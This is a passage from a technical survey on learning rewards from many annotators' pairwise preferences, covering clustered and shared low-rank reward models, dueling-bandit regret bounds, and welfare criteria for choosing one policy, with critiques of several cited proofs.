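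Assigning each annotator to a single cluster also exaggerates the differences between clusters when $n$ is small. Suppose everyone is indifferent between two responses and judges the pair nine times. If we fit two clusters, one will contain the people who chose the first response at least five times, and the other will contain the rest. The estimated gaps are then about +0.56 and −0.56, however many people take part, although the true gap is 0. A mixture model, which gives each annotator a probability of belonging to each cluster, avoids this bias if it is correctly specified.

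### Label discrepancy and the error bound

If annotators in a cluster differ, its fitted reward is wrong for some of them. Park and colleagues measure this with the *label discrepancy*, which is the largest difference in average log-likelihood that any reward in the model can have between two sources of answers. For linear rewards it has a simple form when both sources answer the same kinds of questions. Since $\log\sigma(t) - \log\sigma(-t) = t$, the discrepancy between annotator $m$ and the cluster's average member is

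$$\operatorname{disc}_m = \max_{\|\theta\|\le B}\Big|\mathbb E\big[(p_m(X) - \bar p_k(X))\,\langle\theta, X\rangle\big]\Big| = B\,\Big\|\mathbb E\big[(p_m(X) - \bar p_k(X))\,X\big]\Big\| ,$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the cluster's pooled choice probability. (With frozen scores, $\hat U^\top X$ replaces $X$.) It is zero if everyone in the cluster has the same reward. If there is one score, every pair differs by 1 in it, and half the cluster has a weight of +1 and half −1, the discrepancy is $0.23B$ for every member.

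Let $\overline{\operatorname{disc}}$ be the average over annotators. Under the conditions for individual rewards, plus a stronger one on coverage, Theorem 3.4 of Park and colleagues bounds the average suboptimality over all annotators by

$$\Big(\underbrace{\frac{\log(K/\delta) + rK\log(n/r)}{n} + \frac{r\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{Mn}}_{\text{variance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\overline{\operatorname{disc}}^{\,2}}_{\text{bias}}\Big)^{1/4},$$

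up to constants and a further small term. The covering number $\mathcal N$ is the one from the bound for individual rewards. Adding clusters raises the first term and lowers the discrepancy.

Because of the fourth root, this bound shrinks much more slowly than the square-root bound for individual rewards. Halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. With $r = 10$ and $K = 2$, the term with $rK$ alone falls below 0.1 only after about 2.5 million comparisons per annotator, whereas $\sqrt{r/n}$ reaches 0.1 after 1,000.

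Park and colleagues trace the slower rate to a lemma from federated learning, in which many devices train models together without sharing their data. The lemma bounds the shortfall in average log-likelihood by a term of order $\sqrt{rK/n}$. The bound must hold for every assignment of annotators at once, and the lemma uses a general-purpose inequality to control the inner maximum. Near the true reward, the log-likelihood shortfall is roughly a squared reward error, so converting the shortfall into a reward error takes a second square root. For individual rewards, the proof uses the curvature of the likelihood to get a shortfall of order $1/n$ directly.

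The bound also doesn't reflect the main benefit of clustering, because the term $rK/n$ doesn't shrink as a cluster gains members. With $K = M$, Algorithm 3 fits each annotator separately, yet this term becomes $rM/n$, which is $M$ times too large. A union bound over the $K^M$ assignments and a fine grid of weight vectors would give about $(\log K)/n + rK/(Mn)$ inside the bracket, up to logarithms, so the need to cover every assignment doesn't explain the larger term. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to choosing between clusters and individual rewards.

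The method needs the stronger coverage condition because it doesn't use pessimism. A pessimistic version would need a set of plausible rewards for every possible clustering, which Park and colleagues consider too complicated to analyze. They therefore assume that the data cover every policy well, not only the best one.

They tested the method with two clusters on the same five annotators of Reddit summaries that Liu and colleagues later used. On Llama-3 8B, clustered rewards predicted held-out choices better than a pooled reward (p < 0.006) when they also trained the model's upper layers. Five annotators are too few to show whether a larger population forms clusters.

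### Known groups of unequal size

Sometimes the groups are known in advance, for instance from users' countries, but one of them is small. If group $k$ has $N_k$ of the $N$ comparisons, fitting that group alone gives a squared error of order $d/N_k$. In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues fit each group alone and then choose the policy that maximizes the reward of the worst-off group. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated one of the MaxMin-RLHF experiments and found that the minority needed about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

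Their remedy is to fit all groups together with the shared low-rank model, treating each group as one annotator and restricting the weights as in LoRe. Suppose 19 groups have 10,000 comparisons each and one more group has 2,000, with $d = 1{,}000$, $r = 3$ and $\kappa = 1/4$. Fitted alone, the small group has a squared error of about 2. In the joint fit, if its taste combines directions that the large groups use about equally, its error is roughly 0.006 from its own weights plus 0.06 from the shared directions. If it cares about a direction that no other group uses, only its own 2,000 comparisons help estimate that direction, and the error along it stays near 2.

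Mukherjee and colleagues claim much more. Their key lemma bounds every group's squared error at order $d/N$, as if each group had the whole dataset to itself. This can't be right in general. With two groups and $r = 2$, the columns of $U$ can be the two groups' own rewards, so the model places no restriction on them and the majority's answers give no information about the minority's reward. The proof, in the longer version that Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) posted before publication, contains a sum over groups, each with its own error vector, and treats these vectors as one. A bound on the total error would still hold, but a group with 1% of the data can have up to 100 times the average squared error, so for a small group this bound is no better than the one from fitting it alone.

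The sample-complexity theorem for the worst-off group relies on this lemma. The theorem guarantees that the policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value for that group, including the penalty for moving away from the initial model, once $N$ exceeds the larger of two numbers. The first is of order $d/\epsilon^2$, times a coverage factor. The second is the number needed to identify the worst-off group, and it grows at least as fast as $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$. Each group has a policy that would be best for it alone under the same penalty, and the entropy of that policy's responses measures how spread out they are. $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest difference in this entropy between the worst-off group and any other.

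The lemma that brings in entropy is also false. It claims that the worst-off group always has the highest entropy. If one group gives two responses rewards of 5 and 5 and another gives them 0 and 1, the first group is indifferent and so has the higher entropy, but the second is worse off under every policy. Even without these problems, the second number would be enormous, with a factor of about 66 million when $\Delta_{\min}$ is a tenth of the largest possible entropy.

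A safer calculation starts from the smallest group. Fitting that group alone to an error of $\epsilon$ requires $N_k$ of order $d/\epsilon^2$. If the group makes up 1% of a random sample, the whole sample has to be 100 times as large as $N_k$, so recruiting more people from that group is far cheaper than enlarging the whole sample.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of sharing. Mukherjee and colleagues simulated a majority and a minority on two tasks. In the first, a model continued film reviews. The majority wanted short texts, and the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. In the second, a model solved school math problems, and both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The other 80% was brevity for the majority and step-by-step guiding questions for the minority. The table gives the minority's mean score when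 the policy maximizes the reward of the worse-off group:

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, groups fitted alone | Reviews, shared | Math, groups fitted alone | Math, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A policy trained on the true scores reached 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on math. Sharing helped on reviews regardless of the minority's share of the data. On math it helped only up to a minority share of 10%, above which fitting the groups separately did better. The minority's math score without sharing fell from 0.24 to 0.14 when its share of the data rose from 1% to 5%. More data shouldn't lower the score, so results probably vary between training runs by far more than the reported uncertainties of about 0.003.

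There were two groups, and $r$ was 2 for the reviews and 16 for the math problems. With fixed features, the shared model can therefore represent any pair of rewards, so its best fit is the same as two separate fits. The improvement must come from something else, such as how training proceeds when both groups' data update the same layer.

In a third experiment, on dialogues, the majority was the worse-off group, which the method is meant to protect. With a minority of 1%, sharing raised the minority's score from −0.04 to 0.02 but lowered the majority's from −0.12 to −0.33.

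### When people within a group disagree

Annotators from the same country or age group rarely all have the same reward. When they differ, the group's estimate converges to a pooled reward, with the bias that pooling causes.

Grouping helps more when more of the disagreement lies between groups. Suppose annotators' reward gaps have a variance of 1 around the population's average, and group membership accounts for 20% of it. Even a perfectly estimated group reward then has a mean squared error of about 0.8 for individual members. With $r = 10$ known shared directions and $\kappa = 1/4$, personal weights become more accurate than the group reward after about 50 answers. They become more accurate than a reward pooled over everybody after about 40, so these groups are hardly better than none. If membership accounted for 90% of the variance, personal weights would need 400 answers to match the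 group reward, which would be the better choice for most users.

Protecting the worst-off group doesn't protect its worst-off members either. Suppose 90% of a group prefer response A to response B by a gap of 2, and the other 10% prefer B by a gap of 4. The group's pooled gap is 1.35 in favor of A. A rule that compares groups uses only this number, so it treats the whole group as mildly in favor of A, including the 10% who strongly prefer B.

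## Regret bounds when comparisons are chosen one at a time

The error bounds so far mostly take the comparisons as given. A deployed system can instead choose which two responses to show, and learn from each answer before choosing the next pair. But users see these responses while the system learns, so asking about bad ones makes their experience worse.

Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, survey work on the standard model of this problem. In each of $T$ rounds of a dueling bandit, a user arrives, and the learner shows two options and observes which one the user prefers. (A "bandit" is a slot machine. In the original problem, a gambler tries several machines and sees a payout each time. In a duel, the learner only sees which option won.)

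The *regret* is the total reward that users lose because the learner did not show them the best option. If $m_t$ is the user in round $t$, $a_t^*$ their best available option, and $a_{t,1}$ and $a_{t,2}$ the options shown, then

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^T \Big( R_{m_t}(a_t^*) - \tfrac12 R_{m_t}(a_{t,1}) - \tfrac12 R_{m_t}(a_{t,2}) \Big).$$

If the best option has a reward of 1 and the learner shows options with rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, the regret for that round is 0.4.

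Regret counts the full loss from showing two terrible options, while an error bound for a fixed dataset doesn't count it at all. An error in the estimated reward, however, causes regret only if it changes which options the learner shows. The learner can also fill gaps in the data. In the example by Zhu and colleagues where a single comparison covers one of the features, an online learner could ask about that feature again. Because the learner finds out about an option by showing it, online methods are usually optimistic, meaning that they rate uncertain options generously.

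If regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the average regret per round falls like $1/\sqrt T$, the same rate at which reward errors shrink on a fixed dataset. A round has zero regret only if both options are as good as the best one. When there is a single best option, the learner can achieve this only by comparing that option with itself, and the answer contains no information about the reward because the feature difference $X$ is zero.

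### Regret for a single user

For one user with a linear reward, no learner can guarantee a regret below order $d\sqrt T$. Earlier algorithms had a regret of order $d\sqrt T/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is again $p(1-p)$ for the most lopsided comparison possible. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, show that the factor $1/\gamma$ is unnecessary for large $T$. Their learner picks the pair that maximizes the sum of both estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the gap between them. Its regret is, up to constants and logarithms,

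$$2d\sqrt T + \frac{d^3}{\gamma}.$$

As the learner improves, both options approach the best one and the answers become close to coin flips, the most informative kind, so lopsided duels matter only early on. With $d = 20$, a largest reward gap of 4 and $T = 10^8$, the new expression is about 850,000 and the old one 11 million. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as learning from numerical rewards.

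### Finding clusters of users along the way

Running a separate learner for each of $M$ users wastes information if many of them share a reward. *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes that users fall into $K$ clusters with parameters $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_K$, as in the clustered model for fixed datasets. Each round's user is drawn at random from the population, and the $J$ available options have random features. The learner knows neither the clusters nor their number.

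It keeps a graph with one node per user. At the start, an edge connects every pair of users, so everybody belongs to one cluster. There is no separate exploration phase, and the learner only ever removes edges. Each round has five steps:

1. When a user arrives, the learner takes everyone connected to them in the graph, directly or through other users, as their current cluster.
2. It fits one reward to all earlier comparisons from that cluster, using logistic regression with a small penalty.
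3. The first option, $a_1$, is the one with the highest estimated reward.
4. The second option is the one that maximizes estimated reward plus a bonus proportional to $\frac1\gamma\|\phi(a)-\phi(a_1)\|_{V^{-1}}$. Here $V$ is the sum of $XX^\top$ over the cluster's comparisons, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The bonus is large if the option differs from the first one in a direction that the cluster's earlier comparisons covered poorly.
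5. After the answer, the learner refits this user's own reward from their answers alone. It then cuts their edge to any user whose own estimate is further away than the two users' error margins combined.

The estimate for a user who has answered few questions has a wide error margin, so that user keeps their edges to everyone. One such user is enough to connect two clusters that the learner would otherwise separate. The learner therefore cannot separate the clusters until every user has answered enough questions, and each user arrives only once every $M$ rounds on average.

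Suppose the parameters of different clusters are at least $\rho$ apart, and let $\tilde\lambda$ measure how much the options vary in the direction in which they vary least. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of order

$$M\Big(\frac{d}{\gamma^2\tilde\lambda\rho^2} + \frac{1}{\tilde\lambda^2}\Big)\log T \;+\; \frac d\gamma\sqrt{KT}.$$

The first term comes from finding the clusters. The proof requires each user's own estimate to be within $\rho/4$ of the truth so that the clusters can be separated reliably. The squared error after $n$ answers is of order $d/(\gamma^2\tilde\lambda n)$, so $n$ has to be of order $d/(\gamma^2\tilde\lambda\rho^2)$, and halving $\rho$ quadruples the number of answers needed.

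The second term is the regret once the clusters are correct. Cluster $k$ then behaves like a single user who appears in $T_k$ rounds, with a regret of order $d\sqrt{T_k}/\gamma$. The sum over clusters is largest when the rounds are split evenly among them, which gives $K\cdot d\sqrt{T/K}/\gamma = d\sqrt{KT}/\gamma$. Separate learners are equivalent to $M$ clusters of one user each, so their bound is $d\sqrt{MT}/\gamma$. With 200 users in 5 clusters, clustering lowers this term by a factor of $\sqrt{40}\approx 6.3$ and reaches any given average regret per round in one fortieth of the rounds.

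The table uses these numbers of users and clusters with $d = 20$, as in one of the simulations by Wang and colleagues. It assumes rewards between −1 and 1 (so $\gamma = 0.105$), $\rho = 1$, and $\tilde\lambda = 1/d$, the largest possible value when feature vectors have length at most 1. It omits all constants.

| Rounds $T$ | Rounds per user | Finding the clusters | Afterwards | Separate learners |
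|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 5,000 | 101 million | 0.4 million | 2.7 million |
| $10^8$ | 500,000 | 135 million | 4 million | 27 million |
| $10^{10}$ | 50 million | 169 million | 43 million | 269 million |
| $10^{12}$ | 5 billion | 203 million | 426 million | 2,690 million |

The first term grows only logarithmically with $T$, so Wang and colleagues drop it and summarize the bound as $d\sqrt{KT}/\gamma$. But in this example it is the larger term until $T$ reaches about $2\times10^{11}$. The clustering guarantee becomes better than the one for separate learners only after about 5 billion rounds, or 26 million per user. The proof's constants make this worse. With them and $\delta = 0.05$, the proof guarantees correct clusters only after about 150 million answers per user.

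These figures reflect the proof more than the difficulty of the problem. The Fisher information suggests that if the learner showed random pairs of options with random unit feature vectors, about 13,000 answers per user would bring each estimate within $\rho/4$.

### What the gap and the varied options contribute

The assumed gap $\rho$ excludes populations whose tastes vary gradually. If users' tastes are spread evenly along a line, neighbors are too similar for the learner to cut the edges between them. A chain of neighbors then connects users at opposite ends, and the learner treats them all as one cluster.

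The variety of the options, $\tilde\lambda$, ensures that each user's own answers reveal their whole parameter. If no two options ever differed in some feature, two clusters that disagreed only about that feature would look the same. (They would also want the same options, so confusing them would do no harm.)

$\tilde\lambda$ is usually far below $1/d$. It allows for the worst case, a learner that always picks the option with the least informative features, so it shrinks rapidly as the number of options grows. For 20 options whose features are random unit vectors in 20 dimensions, the theorem's formula gives about $10^{-15}$.

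The proof also has a gap here. Wang and colleagues claim that the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of $XX^\top$ over a user's comparisons grows at least linearly with the number of comparisons. They take this step from work on numerical rewards, where the learner shows one option at a time and every option adds information. In a duel, $X$ is zero whenever the learner shows the same option twice. When one option is clearly the best in most rounds, a regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible only if the learner shows the best option twice in nearly every round. The sum of $XX^\top$ then grows too slowly for the claim to hold. In a long run, the error margins therefore become too narrow, and the learner may cut edges within a true cluster.

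The bound would probably keep its form if the learner showed random pairs until every user had answered enough questions, and then fixed the clusters for good. This phase would also add regret proportional to $M\log T$. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of random feature differences, which is 0.1 in the example with random unit vectors, would replace $\tilde\lambda$ in the bound.

The factor $1/\gamma$ in the second term is probably avoidable too, although Wang and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of learning from comparisons. Running Ben Yahmed and colleagues' algorithm once for each known cluster would give a bound of $2d\sqrt{KT} + Kd^3/\gamma$, in which $1/\gamma$ does not multiply $\sqrt{T}$.

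In the simulations with 200 users and in an experiment with film ratings, the clustering method had much lower regret than separate learners. The advantage was larger with two clusters than with five, as the bound predicts. Separate learners were the only alternative that Wang and colleagues tested with linear rewards. The method starts by pooling all users, so some of its advantage may come from this rather than from finding the right clusters.

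### Users with shared low-rank rewards

For the shared low-rank model, $\theta_m = U\alpha_m$, one can work out what the best possible regret would look like from the single-user lower bound of $d\sqrt T$. If $U$ is known, every user is a separate problem with $r$ unknowns and $T/M$ rounds, so the total regret is at least of order $M\cdot r\sqrt{T/M} = r\sqrt{MT}$. A population with $r$ clusters is also a special case of the model, and its regret is at least of order $d\sqrt{rT}$ even if the learner knows the clusters. The best one can hope for in general is therefore

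$$r\sqrt{MT} + d\sqrt{rT}, \qquad\text{compared with } d\sqrt{MT} \text{ for separate learners.}$$

With $d = 4{,}000$, $r = 10$ and $M = 1{,}000$, this would be a tenfold reduction.

Nobody seems to have published an algorithm with such a guarantee for comparisons. For numerical rewards, the literature on multi-task representation learning for linear bandits gives regret bounds for users with a shared low-rank structure. *Federated Linear Dueling Bandits* (2025) combines comparisons from many users without collecting their raw data in one place, but it assumes that all users have the same reward.

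A weaker bound follows from results on fixed datasets. Suppose the learner shows each user $n_0$ random pairs, estimates the rewards jointly, and from then on always shows the option with the highest estimated reward. If feature differences are Gaussian, the method of Cai and colleagues followed by a separate fit of each user's weights has a squared error of order $(r + dr/M)/n_0$. The regret is then roughly

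$$Mn_0 + T\sqrt{\frac{r+dr/M}{n_0}}, \qquad\text{which the best choice of } n_0 \text{ makes } \; T^{2/3}\big(r(M+d)\big)^{1/3}.$$

So the users' shared structure can reduce regret under comparisons. What is missing is a proof of the $\sqrt T$ rate.

The theorem of Ben Yahmed and colleagues covers general classes of rewards, but it doesn't provide this proof. Its leading term is $\sqrt T$ times the square root of the product of two factors. One grows with the number of free parameters, which is about $r(M+d)$ here. The other is the *eluder dimension*, roughly the length of the longest sequence of duels in which no outcome can be predicted from the earlier ones. For low-rank rewards, the eluder dimension can be as large as $Md$, because even a rank-1 model can contain one user with one unusual taste that questions to other users or about other features don't reveal. Even if one extended the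 theorem to users who change from round to round, the resulting bound would be worse than the one for separate learners. A better proof would have to use the diversity condition, which excludes such isolated tastes. The gap therefore looks real, but it may reflect a lack of attempts more than a fundamental obstacle.

### One choice for all users

Sometimes a single choice has to serve everybody, such as the music in a shared workplace. Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, study a learner who shows every pair to all $M$ users and observes all their answers. Their users needn't have linear rewards, or even follow the Bradley–Terry model. Each user only has to have a favorite $a_m^*$ that they prefer to every other option more than half the time. The score of an option for user $m$ is

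$$s_m(a) = 2\,P_m(a \succ a_m^*),$$

so the favorite scores 1 and an option that never beats it scores 0. The learner looks for a lottery over the $J$ options that maximizes the product of the users' expected scores (their Nash welfare), and regret is the shortfall in this product.

For a Bradley–Terry user, an option whose reward is $g$ below the favorite's has a score of $2/(1+e^g)$, which is 0.54 for a gap of 1 and 0.04 for a gap of 4. Adding a constant to all of a user's rewards doesn't change the score, so the score doesn't require a convention such as the constant $C_0$ of Zhong and colleagues.

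Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that every learner has a worst-case regret of at least order $T^{2/3}\min(J,M)^{1/3}$. To measure how much a user likes an option, the learner has to compare it with that user's favorite, which everyone else may hate. Showing such a favorite makes the product zero, so these duels incur high regret. If there are $q$ good candidates and the best is better than the rest by $\epsilon$, finding it takes about $q/\epsilon^2$ of these duels, while not finding it adds about $\epsilon T$ regret. The regret from searching equals the regret from not finding the best candidate at $\epsilon = (q/T)^{1/3}$, which gives a regret of order $q^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

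In *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023) find a similar rate, $d^{2/3}T^{2/3}$, when the aim is to show the option with the highest Borda count. An option's Borda count also depends on its duels with poor options.

The lower bound of Ahmed and Ghasemi doesn't apply to users who follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their proof relies on two good options that the learner can tell apart only by comparing each with a bad one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the option that beats the bad one more often also has the higher reward, and comparing the two good options directly shows this at least as clearly. A regret of order $\sqrt T$ may therefore be possible with linear Bradley–Terry rewards.

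For their own model, Ahmed and Ghasemi give an algorithm that first finds each user's favorite in a tournament, then compares every option with every favorite a fixed number of times, and finally plays the lottery with the highest estimated product. A second version spreads the exploration over all rounds. With $F$ different favorites, the regret of both is at most of order

$$\frac{JM}{\Delta^2} + M^{2/3}(JF)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

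up to logarithms and a small further term, where $\Delta$ is the smallest distance of any preference probability from 1/2. The dependence on $T$ matches the lower bound, but with ten users, ten options and ten favorites, the second term is ten times larger than the lower bound. Ahmed and Ghasemi leave this gap open.

They also simulated ten users and ten options. The table shows averages over 30 runs:

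| What the learner plays | Regret | Total score of the worst-off user | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery with the highest product | 202 | 70,500 | 110,200 |
| Option with the highest sum | 405 | 47,100 | 113,500 |
| Each user's favorite equally often | 577 | 73,600 | 100,100 |

Maximizing the product instead of the sum raised the worst-off user's score by 50% and lowered the average by 3%. Playing everyone's favorite equally often, which requires no scores, did as well for the worst-off user but gave a lower average.

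### When disagreement counts as error

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, also collect several answers to every comparison, but assume that there is one correct reward. In each of $T$ episodes, $M$ sources judge the learner's result against that of a fixed reference policy. A source may deviate from the correct choice probability, but its absolute deviations may add up to at most $\omega$ over all episodes. Regret is the shortfall in the probability that an ideal judge prefers the learner's result to the reference. As a function of $T$, $M$ and $\omega$, Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound of order

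$$\sqrt{T/M} + \omega$$

up to logarithms, and a lower bound of order $\max\{\sqrt{T/M},\,\omega\}$. More sources average out random errors, but they don't help if all sources deviate in the same direction.

With 10,000 episodes and 100 sources, the first term is 10. If every source is off by one percentage point in each episode, $\omega$ is 100 and dominates the bound. A learner that pools all answers and ignores the deviations can have much larger regret, of order $\min\{\omega\sqrt T, T\}$, which in this example is 10,000, the largest regret possible. Shi and colleagues avoid this by giving less weight to comparisons the learner is still uncertain about.

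This bound is of little use when annotators have lasting differences in taste. The limit $\omega$ must hold for any sequence of comparisons, even one that repeats a single pair. If a source's choice probability is off by 0.1 on a pair that the learner can show in every episode, $\omega$ must be at least $0.1T$. The regret bound then grows in proportion to $T$, no matter how many sources there are.

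## From reward errors to a welfare guarantee

Choosing one policy for everybody requires deciding how to weigh one annotator's gain against another's loss, even when their rewards are known perfectly. That decision also affects how much harm errors in the estimated rewards can do.

### Three criteria from one family

Let $V_m(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ to annotator $m$, which is the reward they get on average over all prompts. Zhong and colleagues turn the $M$ values into one number with a welfare criterion from the *isoelastic* family,

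$$W_p(v) = \Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M v_m^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

where all values must be positive. At $p = 1$ this is the average, or utilitarian, criterion. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, and as $p$ goes to $-\infty$ it becomes the minimum, or egalitarian criterion. The lower $p$ is, the more the criterion favors people who have little.

Three policies with different values for Anna and Ben are enough to make the criteria disagree:

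| Policy | Anna | Ben | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **5.5** | 3.2 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | **4.2** | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

Policy A is best for any $p$ above about 0.52, policy C is best below −1, and policy B is best in between. (All of this assumes that Anna's and Ben's rewards share a zero and a unit.)

It also matters whether we aggregate rewards or policy values. Park and colleagues combine the annotators' reward models into a single one, using a family of rules based on six axioms from social choice theory, and then find a policy for that reward. Zhong and colleagues combine the values that annotators assign to whole policies. Suppose there are two equally common prompts. On each, a compromise response gives Anna and Ben 0.4 each. Another response gives Anna 1 and Ben 0 on the first prompt, and the reverse on the second.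 If we choose the response with the highest minimum reward on each prompt, we get the compromise both times. If we choose the policy with the highest minimum value, we get the other response both times, because it gives each person 0.5 on average.

### Pessimism

If we treat the estimated rewards as exact and pick the policy with the highest estimated welfare, we will often pick one whose welfare we have overestimated. The largest overestimates occur where there is little data.

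Zhong and colleagues therefore put a confidence set around each estimate. It contains every parameter $\theta$ of length at most $B$ with

$$\|\theta - \hat\theta_m\|_{\Sigma_m} \le \Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the error bound for joint estimation (the square root of the bound on the squared error). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the $M$ sets contain all $M$ true parameters. The pessimistic welfare $\hat J(\pi)$ of a policy is its welfare under the least favorable parameters in these sets, and the method chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximizes $\hat J$.

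This looks like a difficult minimization over $M$ parameters at once, but it separates. Welfare never falls when somebody's value rises, and each annotator has their own confidence set, so the worst case for welfare is the worst case for each person separately. Let $\bar\phi(\pi)$ be the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and $\hat V_m(\pi)$ its estimated value. If we ignore the cap $B$, annotator $m$'s worst case is

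$$\underline V_m(\pi) = \hat V_m(\pi) - \Gamma\,\|\bar\phi(\pi)\|_{\Sigma_m^{-1}} .$$

Pessimism therefore subtracts a penalty from each estimated value, and the penalty is large if the annotator's comparisons hardly covered the policy's features. (For the geometric mean we need the cap, because it keeps every worst case positive.)

In the earlier example with 990 comparisons about length and 10 about safety warnings, the typical error in the data norm was 0.09. Suppose $\Gamma$ is set to this value and the estimated weights are 0.4 for length and 1.0 for warnings. With only ten comparisons about warnings, an estimate of 1.0 would not be very surprising even for someone who didn't care about them. A response with one unit of length and no warning has an estimated reward of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.09, so its pessimistic reward is 0.31. A response with a warning and no length has an estimated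 reward of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.91, so its pessimistic reward is 0.09. The method therefore picks the longer response.

### From the reward error to the welfare loss

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true welfare of a policy and $\pi^*$ the policy that maximizes it. Zhong and colleagues split the suboptimality of $\hat\pi$ into three differences:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

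The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat J$. The last bracket is at most zero because the true parameters lie in the confidence sets, so the pessimistic welfare can't exceed the true welfare. Hence

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*) .$$

The right side involves only the best policy, so the data need not be informative about the bad ones. Without pessimism, the last bracket could be positive, and the bound would also have to include the error at the policy the method chose.

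Now let $\tilde\theta_m$ be the least favorable parameter for annotator $m$ under $\pi^*$. The true and the least favorable parameter are each within $\Gamma$ of $\hat\theta_m$, so they are within $2\Gamma$ of each other. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$V_m(\pi^*) - \underline V_m(\pi^*) = \langle \theta_m - \tilde\theta_m,\, \bar\phi(\pi^*)\rangle \;\le\; 2\Gamma\, C_m, \qquad C_m = \|\bar\phi(\pi^*)\|_{\Sigma_m^{-1}} .$$

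The coverage coefficient $C^*$ is the largest of the $C_m$, so replacing the true parameters with the least favorable ones lowers each annotator's value by at most $2\Gamma C^*$.

If every value falls by at most $\epsilon$, welfare also falls by at most $\epsilon$, whether it is measured by the average or the minimum. For the average, this is immediate. For the minimum, suppose Ben has the lowest value after the change. His value before the change was at most $\epsilon$ higher, and the original minimum can't have been above that.

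The geometric mean can enlarge errors. If Anna's value is 1 and Ben's is 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.1. Lowering Ben's value by 0.01 reduces the mean to zero, a welfare loss ten times the error. If 99 people have a value of 1 and one person has a value of a millionth, the geometric mean is 0.87, and an error of a millionth can again reduce it to zero. The derivative of the geometric mean with respect to $v_m$ is $W_0/(Mv_m)$, which grows without bound as $v_m$ approaches zero.

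Zhong and colleagues rule this out by adding a constant $C_0 > BL$ to all rewards, so that every reward lies between $C_0 - BL$ and $C_0 + BL$. They prove that the welfare error is at most the average of the individual errors times the ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit. Adding the constant doesn't change anybody's choices, but it does affect the bound, since the ratio is 3 if $C_0 = 2BL$ and 21 if $C_0 = 1.1BL$.

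(Why is the minimum safe when it cares even more about the worst-off? For negative $p$, the derivatives of $W_p$ add up to at most $M^{1/|p|}$, so errors can grow by at most this factor. It falls to 1 as $p$ goes to $-\infty$, and it has no limit as $p$ approaches 0 from below.)

### The same rate for all three criteria

Putting the steps together gives the main guarantee. Under the conditions of the theorem on joint estimation, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

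$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; C^*\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac M\delta\Big)} .$$

Zhong and colleagues prove this for Nash welfare in Theorem 3.4 and for the other two criteria in Theorem 3.8. They conclude that the choice of criterion mainly determines the social goal rather than the difficulty of learning.

That conclusion is a little too strong, for two reasons. First, the coverage coefficient depends on $\pi^*$, which differs between criteria, so the same data may cover the utilitarian optimum well and the egalitarian one badly. Second, for the average, the proof needs only the mean of the individual errors, so one could define a single confidence set by the total error over all annotators, which has a better bound. In the earlier example with a thousand annotators, this would reduce the expression in brackets from about 2,250 to 280. This doesn't work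 for the minimum, because one annotator might account for most of the total error and also be the worst-off.

### How large the coverage coefficient is

Zhong and colleagues assume that $C^*$ is bounded, but it can depend on $d$. The average of $X^\top\Sigma_m^{-1}X$ over an annotator's own comparisons is $d$, so with only one prompt, $C^*$ is about $\sqrt d$ if the best response's feature vector resembles a typical feature difference in the data. That is 64 when $d = 4{,}096$. With many prompts, $C^*$ can be much smaller, because $\bar\phi(\pi^*)$ is an average over prompts and the differences between them partly cancel.

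The confidence sets limit only the distance from $\hat\theta_m$, so they also allow rewards far outside the shared directions. Restricting the sets to parameters near the span of $\hat U$ should reduce $\sqrt d$ to about $\sqrt r$ in the one-prompt case, plus a term for the error in $\hat U$.

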